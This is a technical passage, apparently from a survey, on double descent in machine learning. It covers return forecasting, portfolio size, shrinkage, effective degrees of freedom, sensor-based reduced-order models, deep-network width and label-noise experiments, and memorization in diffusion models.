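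*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) provides some evidence against an even spread. It builds portfolios from very large numbers of candidate components using 180 months of training data, and compares the minimum-norm fit with the exact fit that has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. As the size ratio grows, the average return of the minimum-norm portfolio levels off, much like E in the table above, while that of the sparse portfolio improves overall. The minimum-norm portfolio has the higher Sharpe ratio at size ratios of up to 1,000, but at 2.4 million the sparse one does, which should not happen if all components mattered equally.

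**Included and omitted predictors are nearly uncorrelated.** The sum of the squared covariances between the two groups has to be negligible relative to the number of predictors. This condition allows a few common factors behind all the predictors. If the correlations are stronger, the included predictors partly stand in for the omitted ones, and the formula for E gains a term that is never negative. Small models then earn more than the worked example implies, so increasing model size adds less, and the theorem no longer guarantees a steady rise. The theorem also requires the variances of the included predictors along different directions to have the same distribution at every model size.

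The theorem assumes that the added predictors carry signal, so it applies only up to the size of the true model. If the analyst in the worked example added another 10n useless predictors, the Sharpe ratio would fall from 0.052 to 0.037 with a tuned penalty and from 0.050 to 0.036 without a penalty. With random features, the true model has no obvious size, so it is hard to know when the theorem no longer applies.

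The theory assumes that the relation between predictors and returns is stable. The paper on posterior drift instead lets the true coefficients differ between training and use. For independent predictors with equal variances, the expected return is then proportional to the inner product of the two coefficient vectors. The strategy earns nothing on average if the vectors are at right angles, and loses money if they point in opposite directions.

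In the worked example at γ = 10, suppose that the coefficients in the test period are the same size as the training ones but have a correlation of only 0.5 with them. E halves, while L stays the same because it depends only on the training period. The Sharpe ratio falls from 0.050 to 0.025. With a much stronger signal the loss is milder, because E² then makes up a larger part of the risk and shrinks too. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* plots the theoretical Sharpe ratio and confirms that the loss is worst for weak signals and for models past the threshold. If the coefficients instead grow in the same direction, drift increases the strategy's return.

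The paper also looks for drift in market data. It regresses monthly US stock returns on 14 macroeconomic indicators and lagged returns, using rolling windows of 15 years, and runs a change-point algorithm on the estimated coefficients. The clearest break is in December 1982, followed by November 1963 and January 2002, and the algorithm finds three more. This is weak evidence for the timing of the breaks. Neighbouring windows share 179 of their 180 months, so the estimates would change slowly even if the true coefficients were constant, and the algorithm could report this as a break. The number of breaks also depends on an arbitrary minimum segment length.

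The theory assumes that returns and predictors have mean zero. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, point out that it therefore has no intercept, although real market returns have a positive mean. They prove that if the model includes an unpenalised intercept, the infinite penalty that is best for useless predictors makes the forecast equal to the average return in the training sample.

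Forecast error still shows double descent in this no-signal case. With b* = 0, L equals 1/(γ − 1) above the threshold, so R² improves from −1 at γ = 2 to −0.11 at γ = 10. But E is zero, so the Sharpe ratio is zero at every model size. A second descent in error is not evidence that a model can predict returns, though a second ascent in the Sharpe ratio would be if the mean return is zero. If the mean return is positive, a strategy whose forecasts are positive on average can earn money just by holding the market.

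### Model size as the number of assets

Double ascent also appears when the investor chooses how much to put into each of N assets instead of forecasting returns from predictors. *Double Descent in Portfolio Optimization* treats the weights as the parameters, so the size ratio γ is N divided by the number of months of returns, T. The investor estimates the mean and covariance matrix of returns, then computes the weights with the best estimated trade-off between return and risk. When N exceeds T, the investor uses the minimum-norm solution.

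Let θ be the square of the "clairvoyant" Sharpe ratio, which an investor who knew the true means and covariances would achieve. If the assets are uncorrelated, the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio for large N and T is

- for γ below 1: θ√((1 − γ)/(θ + γ))
- for γ above 1: (θ/γ)√((γ − 1)/(θ + γ))

For a fixed θ, the ratio is highest for the smallest portfolios. It falls to zero at γ = 1, recovers to at most about half the clairvoyant value, and then declines again. There is no first ascent, as in the correctly specified timing model.

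The first ascent comes from economics instead of statistics. More assets offer more ways to earn a return for a given risk, so θ rises with N, quickly at first and then hardly at all. The paper illustrates this with T = 100 and θ = 1 + 15(1 − e^(−0.05N)), so that the clairvoyant ratio approaches 4. These values are far above anything in real monthly data, but they make the shape easy to see:

| Assets N | Clairvoyant ratio | Sharpe ratio, uncorrelated assets | Sharpe ratio, strong common factor |
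|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 30 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 90 | 3.98 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 110 | 3.99 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 1.89 | 3.22 |
| 500 | 4.00 | 1.40 | 3.89 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 3.97 |

In the last column, a single factor drives all the assets, and its variance, summed over the assets, is 100 times the variance of one asset's own noise. The factor makes no difference below the threshold, but above it the factor determines whether the second ascent beats the first. With uncorrelated assets, the Sharpe ratio peaks at 30 assets and never returns to that level, while with a strong factor the large portfolio comes close to the clairvoyant ratio.

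The mechanism resembles that of the earlier hidden-variable model, in which many noisy inputs reflect a few common variables. The investor mainly has to find one direction, the factor, and every new asset provides another measurement of it. Each new asset also brings T new returns, whereas a new random feature in Kelly and colleagues' setting only transforms data the analyst already has.

The paper tests the theory on US stocks. It sorts the 1,500 largest stocks into ten groups by each of 70 characteristics, which gives 700 assets, and draws N of them at random. It estimates the weights from the latest 120 months and measures returns from 1977 to 2019, repeating this 100 times for each N. The average annual Sharpe ratio peaks at about 0.8 with 39 assets, drops near 120 assets, and settles around 1.4 with more than 450. The returns are before trading costs. The test includes no ridge penalty,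 so we cannot tell from it how much of the dip a tuned penalty would remove.

The results do not fit well with one of the paper's explanations, that the minimum-norm rule pulls the portfolio toward equal weights, which often do well in practice. With 600 assets, the equal-weighted portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15, against 0.40 for the estimated one, so the estimated portfolio's gain comes from how its weights differ from equal weights.

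The paper also uses its formula to infer the clairvoyant ratio from the observed curve, and puts the ratio's upper limit at 1.44 per year. The calculation appears to mix units. θ should be monthly when T counts months, but the reported numbers fit only if θ is annual. For 39 assets, entering the paper's clairvoyant ratio of 1.11 directly gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.81, close to the observed 0.8, while converting it to monthly terms first gives 0.45. In consistent units, and assuming a very strong factor, the observed performance implies a clairvoyant ratio of about 1.6 at both 39 and 600 assets. The 39 assets would then in principle offer nearly all of the available Sharpe ratio, and almost all of the gain from 39 to 600 assets would come from more accurate weights.

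## Small controlled experiments and what should count as model size

The theory so far assumes a distribution for the data, but the experiments that made the curve widely known mostly used real data. Belkin and colleagues ran these experiments for their 2019 paper, enlarging the model while holding the training set fixed. Some of them isolate model size much more cleanly than others, which later led to a dispute about what the curve means.

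### The experiments of 2019

The cleanest experiments used random Fourier features. Belkin and colleagues drew 10,000 training examples from each of five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), TIMIT (recorded speech) and 20-Newsgroups (posts from online discussion groups). They fitted the class labels by least squares, using the minimum-norm fit when there were more features than examples.

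All five curves peaked at 10,000 features. On MNIST, which has ten classes, the model at the peak did no better than chance, with an error rate of about 90%. With more features, the error fell below the best value that any small model had reached, and it was lowest in the kernel limit, with infinitely many features. The norm of the coefficients also peaked at 10,000 features and then declined. In a toy example with 10 data points and one input, going from 40 to 4,000 random ReLU features reduced the scaled norm from about 695 to about 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother.

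They also ran a simulation with 256 observations of a periodic function, in which the error peaked at 256 waves and the largest models again beat the best small one. This setup favoured large models because its measure of a fit's size suited the true function, giving more weight to coefficients on waves whose true coefficients were smaller.

The neural networks had one hidden layer and learned both layers from 4,000 MNIST images. With ten outputs per image, a network needs about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters to fit the data exactly, and the peak appeared there, at roughly 50 hidden units. But the training procedure changed at the same threshold. Below it, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, the step size shrank over time, and training stopped once every image was classified correctly. Above it, networks started from random weights and trained for 6,000 epochs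 with a fixed step size. Belkin and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment starting from random weights at every size. The results varied more from run to run, but the double descent was still clear.

With decision trees, the way of adding parameters changed too. A decision tree splits the data into groups, called leaves, and forecasts the average outcome in each. An experiment on 10,000 MNIST images first gave a single tree more leaves until it fitted the training data, then averaged a growing number of such trees. A similar experiment used boosting, which adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. The error again fell, rose and fell. Scaling down each tree's contribution more strongly, a form of shrinkage, made the boosting curve less pronounced.

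### Changing only the shrinkage

In Hastie's spline simulation, each of the nine inputs enters through d spline functions (smooth curves joined from pieces), so the model has 9d + 1 parameters and reaches the sample size of 100 at d = 11. The true function contains interactions between inputs, which a sum of one-input curves cannot represent at any d. Tuned ridge also did best with only about 20 parameters, so the extra splines probably added little signal. If so, the second descent must come mainly from smaller coefficients. Consistent with this, the small singular values of the input table grew as the model went from 100 to 270 parameters. Hastie concluded that parameter count alone does not determine a model's complexity.

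Nakkiran and colleagues fitted the labels of images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in ten classes, by ridge regression on random ReLU features, and varied the penalty. With no penalty, or a fixed penalty that was too weak, the classification error on 500 training images showed double descent as they added features. The peak disappeared when they used the best penalty at each size. The same happened when they fixed 500 features and added images. In that case the best penalty (on the total squared error, as in their theorem) appeared to be the same for every sample size. The theorem predicts this for independent normal inputs, although these features are neither independent nor normal.

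Another experiment tests whether the second descent depends on shrinking toward zero specifically. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) uses random ReLU features and 3,000 MNIST images, but biases the large models toward a random point at distance R from zero. In the earlier toy case with inputs 1 and 2 and outcome 5, the exact fit closest to zero is (1, 2), while the exact fit closest to (10, 0) is (9, −2). At R = 0 the usual double descent appeared. As R grew, the large models got worse, and the results moved toward what the textbook bias-variance trade-off predicts. The second descent therefore needs both extra parameters and a rule that picks a suitable exact fit.

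Experiments like these can identify a cause because the researchers change one factor, such as the penalty, and keep the images and features fixed. They give little evidence of how often the peak occurs in practice, since the researchers chose settings where it would be visible, with small training sets and weak penalties or none. Belkin and colleagues explained that the peak is easy to miss because it covers only a narrow range of sizes in neural networks, and because practitioners usually stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving. They also estimated that ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might need a network with a billion parameters to reach the threshold, more than many ImageNet models of the time had.

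### Two changes along one axis

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argued in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the experiments outside deep learning do not contradict the textbook U-shape. They claimed that each of these plots combines two different ways of adding parameters, one after the other, and that the second descent begins exactly where the method switches.

A single tree cannot have more leaves than there are training cases, so adding parameters beyond that point means adding trees, and an average of many trees is a different kind of model. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment on 10,000 MNIST images, varying the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, the error followed a U, or fell and levelled off, as the trees gained leaves. With a fixed number of leaves, adding trees lowered the error until it levelled off. They could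 move or remove the peak by starting to add trees earlier. Boosting gave the same result.

Linear regression seems to have only one way to add parameters, so the argument there takes more work. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to a two-step procedure when p exceeds n:

1. Find the n directions in which the training inputs vary, without looking at the outcomes.
2. Run an ordinary regression of the outcomes on those n directions.

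Until the number of features p reaches the sample size n, each new feature adds a fitted coefficient. After that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and new features only change the directions those coefficients apply to. A regression on the k directions with the most variance lets the experimenter choose k freely. In the experiments, the error followed a U as k grew, while adding features at a fixed k lowered the error until it levelled off. Switching between the two could move the peak to a different size or create several peaks. The experiments also produced a second descent in models that never fit the training data exactly.

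This account gives the same mechanism as the exact theory. Curth and colleagues found that extra features increase the variation along the weakest directions, so the regression no longer divides by tiny numbers. Their way of moving the peak is closely related to shrinkage, because keeping only k directions sets to zero the coefficients that ridge regression would shrink most.

### Effective degrees of freedom

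If the number of coefficients is a poor measure of model size, one alternative is the effective degrees of freedom, which statisticians have long used. It is the sum of the leverages h from the leave-one-out shortcut over all training observations. For least squares with p below n, this sum equals p. For ridge regression, it equals the sum of the fitted shares s/(s + λ) over the directions.

Suppose there are three observations and three independent inputs with a true variance of 1, and the sample variances happen to be 4, 1 and 0.01:

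| Penalty λ | Shares fitted along the three directions | Effective degrees of freedom | Effective parameters on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 3.00 | 101 |
| 0.25 | 94%, 80%, 4% | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 80%, 50%, 1% | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 29%, 9%, 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The model has three coefficients in every row, but a penalty of 0.25 already reduces it to fewer than two effective degrees of freedom. In the worked example with 100 observations, the tuned penalty reduces the 100-parameter model to about 61 effective degrees of freedom. Going from 50 to 1,000 parameters raises that number only from 41 to 79, which also helps explain why the tuned curve has no spike.

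The last column is the measure that Curth and colleagues proposed. Ridge, trees and boosting all produce forecasts that are weighted sums of the training outcomes. The measure is n times the sum of the squared weights behind a forecast, averaged over new cases. If a forecast averages the outcomes of the k most similar training cases, for example, each weight is 1/k and the measure is n/k. They use new cases because the version for training cases does not show the second descent. Once a linear model fits the training data exactly, each training forecast puts a weight of 1 on its own outcome and 0 on all others, so the measure stays at n however many features there are.

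For the same reason, a second descent cannot occur in a setting common in the older statistics literature, where the test cases have the same inputs as the training cases and only the outcomes are new. Every model that fits the training data exactly then makes the same forecasts, with an expected squared error of 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Curth and colleagues give this as another reason why statisticians did not report the pattern earlier, besides the habits that Belkin and colleagues had pointed to.

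When they plotted the test error against the new measure, the points beyond the threshold folded back into U-shaped curves, for trees, boosting and random features alike. The formulas for independent inputs show how this works. For a linear fit, the measure equals n times the noise variance of the forecasts, divided by σ². In the worked example, without a penalty, that gives:

| Parameters p | Effective parameters on training inputs | Effective parameters on new inputs | Excess risk |
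|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 9.00 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.36 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 3.00 |
| 500 | 100 | 25 | 3.45 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 3.71 |

Read from the bottom up, the last four rows form a U, with risk falling from 3.71 at 11 effective parameters to 3.00 at 100, then rising to 10.36 at 1,000. So the very large models are the simple ones by this measure, and their error comes from bias.

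In the table, the models with 50 and 200 parameters both have 100 effective parameters, but their risks are 1.00 and 3.00, so the effective parameter count alone does not determine the risk. The count is also the variance in different units, so risk must rise with it once variance dominates. The U-shape therefore comes partly from how the measure is defined, at least for linear fits.

### Why the raw count still matters

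An analyst who adds features to an unpenalised regression still meets the peak at p = n, whatever the effective count is. The analyst chooses the number of features, but the effective count on new inputs depends on the data and is known only after fitting. Standard software that returns the minimum-norm fit also switches automatically from one way of adding parameters to the other at p = n.

This reply is convincing for regression but weak for trees. Someone who fits a forest chooses the number of trees and the depth of each tree separately, and has no reason to follow the path that produces the peak. Sebastian Buschjäger and Katharina Morik had similarly argued in 2021 that the average number of leaves per tree describes a forest's complexity better than the total does.

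Curth and colleagues call their results complementary to the theory based on raw parameter counts, and they leave out deep networks. The disagreement is thus mostly about whether the curve overturns the textbook trade-off. It has little bearing on where the error peaks or how to remove the peak, and it does not change how well large models perform.

The effective parameter count may also help choose among models that all have zero training error, since calculating it requires the test inputs but not their outcomes. Curth and colleagues tried different tree sizes and learning rates for boosting and compared only the models that fitted the training data almost exactly. Those with fewer effective parameters on the test inputs tended to have lower test error. Curth and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal. A related idea of effective complexity appears in the debate over return forecasts.

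### Outliers in the training data

Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, asks whether the second descent survives gross errors in the training data. The main simulations used 50 observations and between 5 and 5,000 independent inputs, of which 20 affected the outcome, and he averaged the results over 500 repetitions. He added 100 to the outcomes of 10%, 25% or 50% of the training cases, or to some of their input values, and tested on clean data.

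With clean training data and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 or 5, the error of the minimum-norm fit was lowest at 20 inputs, peaked at 50 and then fell, though never back to its minimum. Errors in the inputs changed this pattern little. With corrupted outcomes, the error rose from the start, peaked at 50 inputs and then kept falling. Werner notes that this is no longer double descent, because the error does not fall before the peak. With 5,000 inputs, the error was comparable to that of a model trained on clean data and lower than that of the outlier-resistant methods he tried, a robustness he calls surprising.

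The earlier formulas suggest a less favorable explanation. With 5,000 independent inputs and 50 observations, the minimum-norm fit keeps on average only 1% of each true coefficient, so it predicts almost zero and hardly responds to the training data, corrupted or not. With normally distributed coefficients and a quarter of the outcomes corrupted, the exact formula gives an excess risk of more than 13,000 at 60 inputs and about 44 at 5,000. That is a very large fall, but 44 is still worse than the roughly 20 from always predicting zero. The comparison also leaves out ridge regression, which could reach about 20 at any size with a very large penalty.

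The recovery also depends on the inputs having a mean of zero. When Werner gave them a mean of 5, the error with corrupted outcomes fell from its peak only to about the level of the small models' error.

### Sensors and reduced-order models

Engineers see the same peak when they reconstruct a large system from a few measurements. A reduced-order model describes the state of a system, such as a map of ocean temperatures, as a weighted sum of a few typical patterns, called modes. Engineers estimate the weights from sensor readings at a few locations. Each mode corresponds to a parameter and each sensor to an observation, so adding sensors corresponds to increasing n at a fixed p.

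Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, studied this with weekly sea-surface temperatures from the end of 1989 to the start of 2023. They fixed 100 modes, used up to 200 sensors, and tested all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no choices:

- whether an algorithm placed the sensors or they were placed at random;
- whether the true map contained patterns outside the 100 modes;
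- whether the readings contained noise;
- whether the estimate used a penalty.

In this design, the peak appeared only without a penalty, and only when the readings contained noise or omitted patterns, which the modes could not explain. Without noise or omitted patterns, 100 sensors reconstructed the map exactly. The omitted patterns thus act like the missing signal in the regression theory.

Near 100 sensors, the error reached about 10 times that of always predicting the average map when an algorithm placed the sensors, and more than 100 times when they were placed at random. Random placement also caused a jump in error at only 24 sensors, because one badly placed sensor was enough to make the estimate unstable. Better placement delays the problem but cannot prevent it, because each new sensor adds less new information as the number of sensors approaches 100, much like the last observation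 before the threshold in regression.

The penalty removed the spike completely. It shrinks each mode's weight in inverse proportion to that mode's variance in past data, the kind of weighting that Wu and Xu found best in many settings. With the penalty, even randomly placed sensors gave an error below 0.5 after the first few. When Klishin and colleagues varied its strength, penalties that were too weak left a peak, and ones that were too strong raised the whole curve but kept it falling steadily. They conclude that the penalty's order of magnitude matters more than its exact value.

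Their second case is a simulated wave equation, where the reduced model estimates one term of the equation from a few points at every time step, so errors can build up. Some simulations diverged when the number of points was equal or close to the number of modes. Setting the two numbers equal is common in this field, and Klishin and colleagues call it the "worst possible operating point". An ordinary default can therefore put practitioners at the peak, though this experiment does not measure how often that happens.

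They suggest adding a penalty, using more sensors than modes or, more surprisingly, using fewer. Using fewer sensors than modes together with the penalty reduced both the error and the amount of computation.

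## Experiments on deep networks

No formula gives the error curve of a deep network that learns its own features, so researchers have to train networks of many sizes and compare them. The best-known comparison is *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019). Belkin and colleagues had found the pattern in small networks, and Nakkiran and colleagues looked for it in architectures practitioners used at the time.

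### Wider networks on images and translation

Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width k of two families of image classifiers. The main family was ResNet18, an 18-layer network whose four blocks of layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, with k = 64 in the standard version. The second was a five-layer convolutional network (CNN) with the same pattern of widths. At k = 64, the CNN has 1.56 million parameters and can classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The ResNets were trained for 4,000 epochs and the CNNs for 500,000 steps, in most runs without weight decay. To study label noise, the researchers assigned random wrong labels to up to 20% of the training images and kept those labels fixed throughout training.

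On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the test error only flattened out around the width at which the training error reached about zero. With wrong labels, the plateau became a peak, which grew more prominent and moved to wider networks as the share of wrong labels increased. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, both families had a peak even without added noise. The original labels may already be noisy, though, since *When and how epochwise double descent happens* points out that CIFAR-100 has many more ambiguous or wrong labels than CIFAR-10.

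The third family was the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, trained to translate German into English (160,000 sentences) and English into French (200,000 sentences). The test loss again peaked at an intermediate model size without added noise.

The peak seems to come from variance, as in regression. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNets, each with a fresh draw of wrong labels, and combined their predictions by vote. Compared with a single network, voting helped most near the threshold. Their explanation is that a network just large enough to fit the data has essentially one way of doing so, and forcing that fit to match a few wrong labels makes it worse elsewhere. They also argue that the wrong labels need not be random, and that labels generated by a fixed rule the network could not learn would produce the same peak. The missing signal in the regression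 theory raises the error in the same way.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, narrow down where in the network the peak arises. They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% wrong labels. They classified images both with the network's final linear layer and by a vote among the training images with the most similar features in the last hidden layer. The double descent was in the linear layer, not in the learned features. This strengthens the link to regression, because the final layer is a linear model on features that the rest of the network supplies.

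### Why the threshold is not simply p = n

Belkin's small networks peaked at about ten parameters per training image, one for each class score the fit had to match. By that count, the CNNs trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images should reach the threshold at 500,000 parameters, or k of about 36, whatever the labels are. Counting one parameter per image would give k of about 11. The peak did move to larger k with more training images, but it also moved to larger k with more wrong labels and with data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image.

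Counting parameters does not reliably predict when a network will fit its training data, for three reasons. A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, which is easier than matching ten exact numbers. Correct labels follow patterns that a small network can learn, whereas it has to memorize random labels one by one. Gradient descent may also fail to find an exact fit in the time allowed, even when one exists. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) reached 100% training accuracy on 10,000 MNIST images with 27,562 parameters, about a quarter of the 100,000 that the count suggests.

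Nakkiran and colleagues therefore replace p with the effective model complexity. This is the largest number of training examples on which a given training procedure reaches, on average, a training error close to zero (in practice they used a cutoff of 10%). It depends on the architecture, the labels, the optimizer and the training time. Their hypothesis has three parts:

- if the effective complexity is well below n, any change that raises it lowers the test error;
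- if it is well above n, the same holds;
- if it is close to n, such a change can lower or raise the test error.

For the minimum-norm fit with random features, the effective complexity is just the number of features, which gives back the threshold p = n.

The definition organizes the experiments well, but it predicts little in advance, since one has to train the network to measure its effective complexity. Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal and say that they cannot yet define "well below" or "well above". The second part of the hypothesis, read literally, also fails in linear regression, since the minimum-norm fit can get worse again at very large model sizes.

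### More data and longer training

Adding training data can move a network that was well past the threshold back to it, because n grows while the network stays the same. For some transformer sizes, training on 18,000 sentences gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. For CNNs on CIFAR-10, there was a range of widths where training on four times as many images did not help.

Training a network for longer raises its effective complexity. With 20% wrong labels, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose around the point where it began to fit the training data, and then fell again. The test error of a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. The test error of a small network kept falling.

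*When and how epochwise double descent happens* examined this time curve with ten runs for each width and noise level, using 0% to 10% wrong labels. Wide ResNet18s showed a second descent only with more than about 2.5% wrong labels. At the higher noise levels, the error did not fall below its first minimum during the second descent, so early stopping worked better. The paper explains the second descent with a linear model in which the noise affects the directions that gradient descent learns first, while useful directions with little variance are learned late. Removing slow-to-learn features from the images eliminated the second peak but made the networks worse. Changing the training dynamics also eliminated it, and the resulting networks did at least as well as normally trained ones. This second result is hard to reconcile with the effective-complexity hypothesis, because training still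 passes from a poor fit to an exact one.

### Weight decay and early stopping

The ridge theory suggests that the right weight decay at each width should remove the peak. In their paper on tuned penalties, Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on the five-layer CNNs. They used CIFAR-100 without added label noise because the peak there does not depend on artificial wrong labels. They trained each width for a million steps with several strengths of weight decay. Networks with no weight decay or too little showed double descent. With the best strength at each width, test error was "largely monotonic" in width. The best strength varied with width, which fits the ridge formula, where the best λ changes with model size.

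A fixed weight decay does not reliably remove the peak. In *Deep Double Descent*, CNNs were trained on noisy CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, a common setting, and test error still peaked as width or training time increased. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) used the same value for networks trained on five separate sets of 10,000 CIFAR images. The variance between the five networks still peaked, at a width slightly below the one where they first fitted the training data.

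Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 of fixed size on data with 20% wrong labels, varying only the weight decay, from 0 to 0.1. As they weakened it, the test error followed the same pattern as when they increased the width. This does not happen in linear regression with equal variances, where the error has a single minimum in λ. The result is somewhat uncertain because they used the same initial learning rate for every weight decay, which made some of the training unstable.

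Early stopping removes the peak in most of these experiments. If training stops before the network fits the data, its effective complexity never reaches n. For translation, the best stopping point gave a much lower test loss, and with it more training sentences always helped. The exception is ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without added noise, where double descent in width remained even with the best stopping point for each network. Nobody has proved anything like the ridge theorems for deep networks.

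### When wrong labels make the widest networks worse

The widest networks did well in the experiments described so far, but Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found an exception. When there were enough wrong labels relative to the size of the training set, the test loss rose again at large widths, so a medium width was best. They call this rise in test loss the "final ascent". They found it in two-layer networks on MNIST and in ResNet34, a deeper relative of ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The version published in 2024 added vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

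The amount of label noise needed to produce the final rise varies a lot. With training sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 20% wrong labels, the rise appeared at a weight decay of 0.001 but not at 0.0005. On all of CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, 40% random wrong labels did not produce it, but 30% did when the errors depended on the true class, as human mistakes tend to. More data counteracted the rise. With 60% wrong labels, it appeared when Xue and colleagues trained on a twentieth of MNIST or CIFAR-10, but disappeared with half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.

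Xue and colleagues report that stronger weight decay makes the final rise more pronounced, which sounds like a case against regularization. Their formula for a simple model shows why it isn't. The model has d inputs, p random linear combinations of them as features, and many more observations than either. The outcome's predictable part has variance 1, so always predicting zero has an error of 1. An ordinary regression on the d inputs has an error of κ = σ²d/n. For κ = 0.64, one of the values they plot, the formula gives these excess risks (the penalty is in the paper's scaled units):

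| Features per input, p/d | No penalty | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| no limit | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

With a fixed penalty, the error falls and then rises as the model grows, and the rise is larger for the stronger penalty. But the stronger penalty gives a lower error at every finite size. The curve rises because the penalty reduces the error most for medium-sized models.

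The tuned column is not in the paper but follows from the same formula, and its error keeps falling as p/d grows. A fixed penalty shrinks the coefficients less as features are added, because the features together carry more of each input. At p/d = 10, a penalty of 0.5 leaves about 95% of each coefficient, while the best share for this much noise is 61%. The best penalty grows from about 0.8 at p/d = 2 to about 6 at p/d = 10. So in this model the final rise in error comes from keeping the penalty fixed, not from width itself.

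It is less clear how far this carries over to networks. Xue and colleagues used the same weight decay at every width, so they did not test whether tuning it would remove the rise. The MNIST networks without weight decay also showed a late rise when the noise was high enough, whereas the formula gives a flat line there. The formula also assumes n is far larger than p, so none of its curve lies beyond the interpolation threshold.

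Another remedy in the paper is to fix a random share of the weights at zero before training. In the simple model, keeping a share α of the weights is the same as dividing the penalty by α. In networks with many wrong labels, fixing weights at zero gave a lower test loss than changing the weight decay. It also worked on car photographs with real labelling errors, where the best network kept only part of its weights. Training methods designed for wrong labels behaved like strong weight decay. With one of them, the rise appeared on the full CIFAR-10 dataset at 40% random wrong labels. Xue and colleagues again recommend a large sample before trusting the widest network.

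Kim and colleagues traced the late rise in their MNIST networks to slow training. Slow training is unlikely to be the only cause here, since the rise depends on the share of wrong labels and on the sample size.

### Recent sweeps without a clear peak

With clean labels and ordinary training, recent sweeps on easy data often show no peak in test error. Johannsen trained four-layer networks on 10,000 MNIST images without weight decay, five times at each width. Test accuracy rose from 89.7% at 8 units per layer to 95.4% at 32 units, where the networks first fitted every training image, and then to about 96.9% at 512 units, never falling by more than 0.1 points. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026, *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*) trained networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units on MNIST, also without an explicit penalty, and saw only part of the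 double descent pattern.

Johannsen does report a peak for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but the numbers do not support that reading:

| Channels | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72,990 | 39.8% | 32.9% ± 1.7 |
| 8 | 152,082 | 45.8% | 27.6% ± 17.5 |
| 16 | 337,050 | 90.7% | 56.1% ± 2.3 |
| 32 | 814,122 | 100.0% | 65.8% ± 0.1 |
| 64 | 2,196,810 | 99.9% | 69.7% ± 0.5 |
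| 96 | 4,150,890 | 99.9% | 72.0% ± 0.3 |

The dip is at 8 channels, where the networks got fewer than half of their training images right, so it is far from the interpolation threshold. The spread of 17.5 points suggests that some of the five runs failed to train. From 16 channels on, where the threshold is, accuracy only improves. The sweep is also a weak test of width. In the same paper's comparison of optimizers, the 32-channel network reached 84.7% on CIFAR-10, 19 points more than in the table, so some difference in training affected accuracy more than going from 32 to 96 channels did.

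These results are consistent with *Deep Double Descent*, which also found no peak on CIFAR-10 without label noise. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, Wilson still found a peak in test loss as the width of ResNet-18s increased.

### Diffusion models

Fitting the training data exactly harms diffusion models, which generate images. In training, the researcher adds random noise to a real image and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Two papers from 2026 find that the second descent does not make very large diffusion models good, even though the training problem is a regression with squared loss.

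Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that no network of any architecture can have both a very small training loss and a very small test loss unless the sample is enormous. The reason is that the noise-removing function with the lowest training loss leads back to the training images themselves. With one common weighting of the noise levels, the sample size has to be at least

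(8σ√d)^(−d'/2),

where σ is the smallest noise level in training, d the number of pixel values and d' the number of dimensions along which the images really vary. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. With σ = 0.001, the bound is about 200,000 images if d' is 30, and about 40 billion if d' is 60. The bound has no force, however, unless σ is below about 0.002, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image with values from 0 to 1. For somewhat larger noise levels, the case rests on experiments.

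Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets, a common architecture for image generation, to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. As the networks widened, they first generated poor images, then good new ones, and finally copies of the training images. The test loss fell and then rose, with no second descent.

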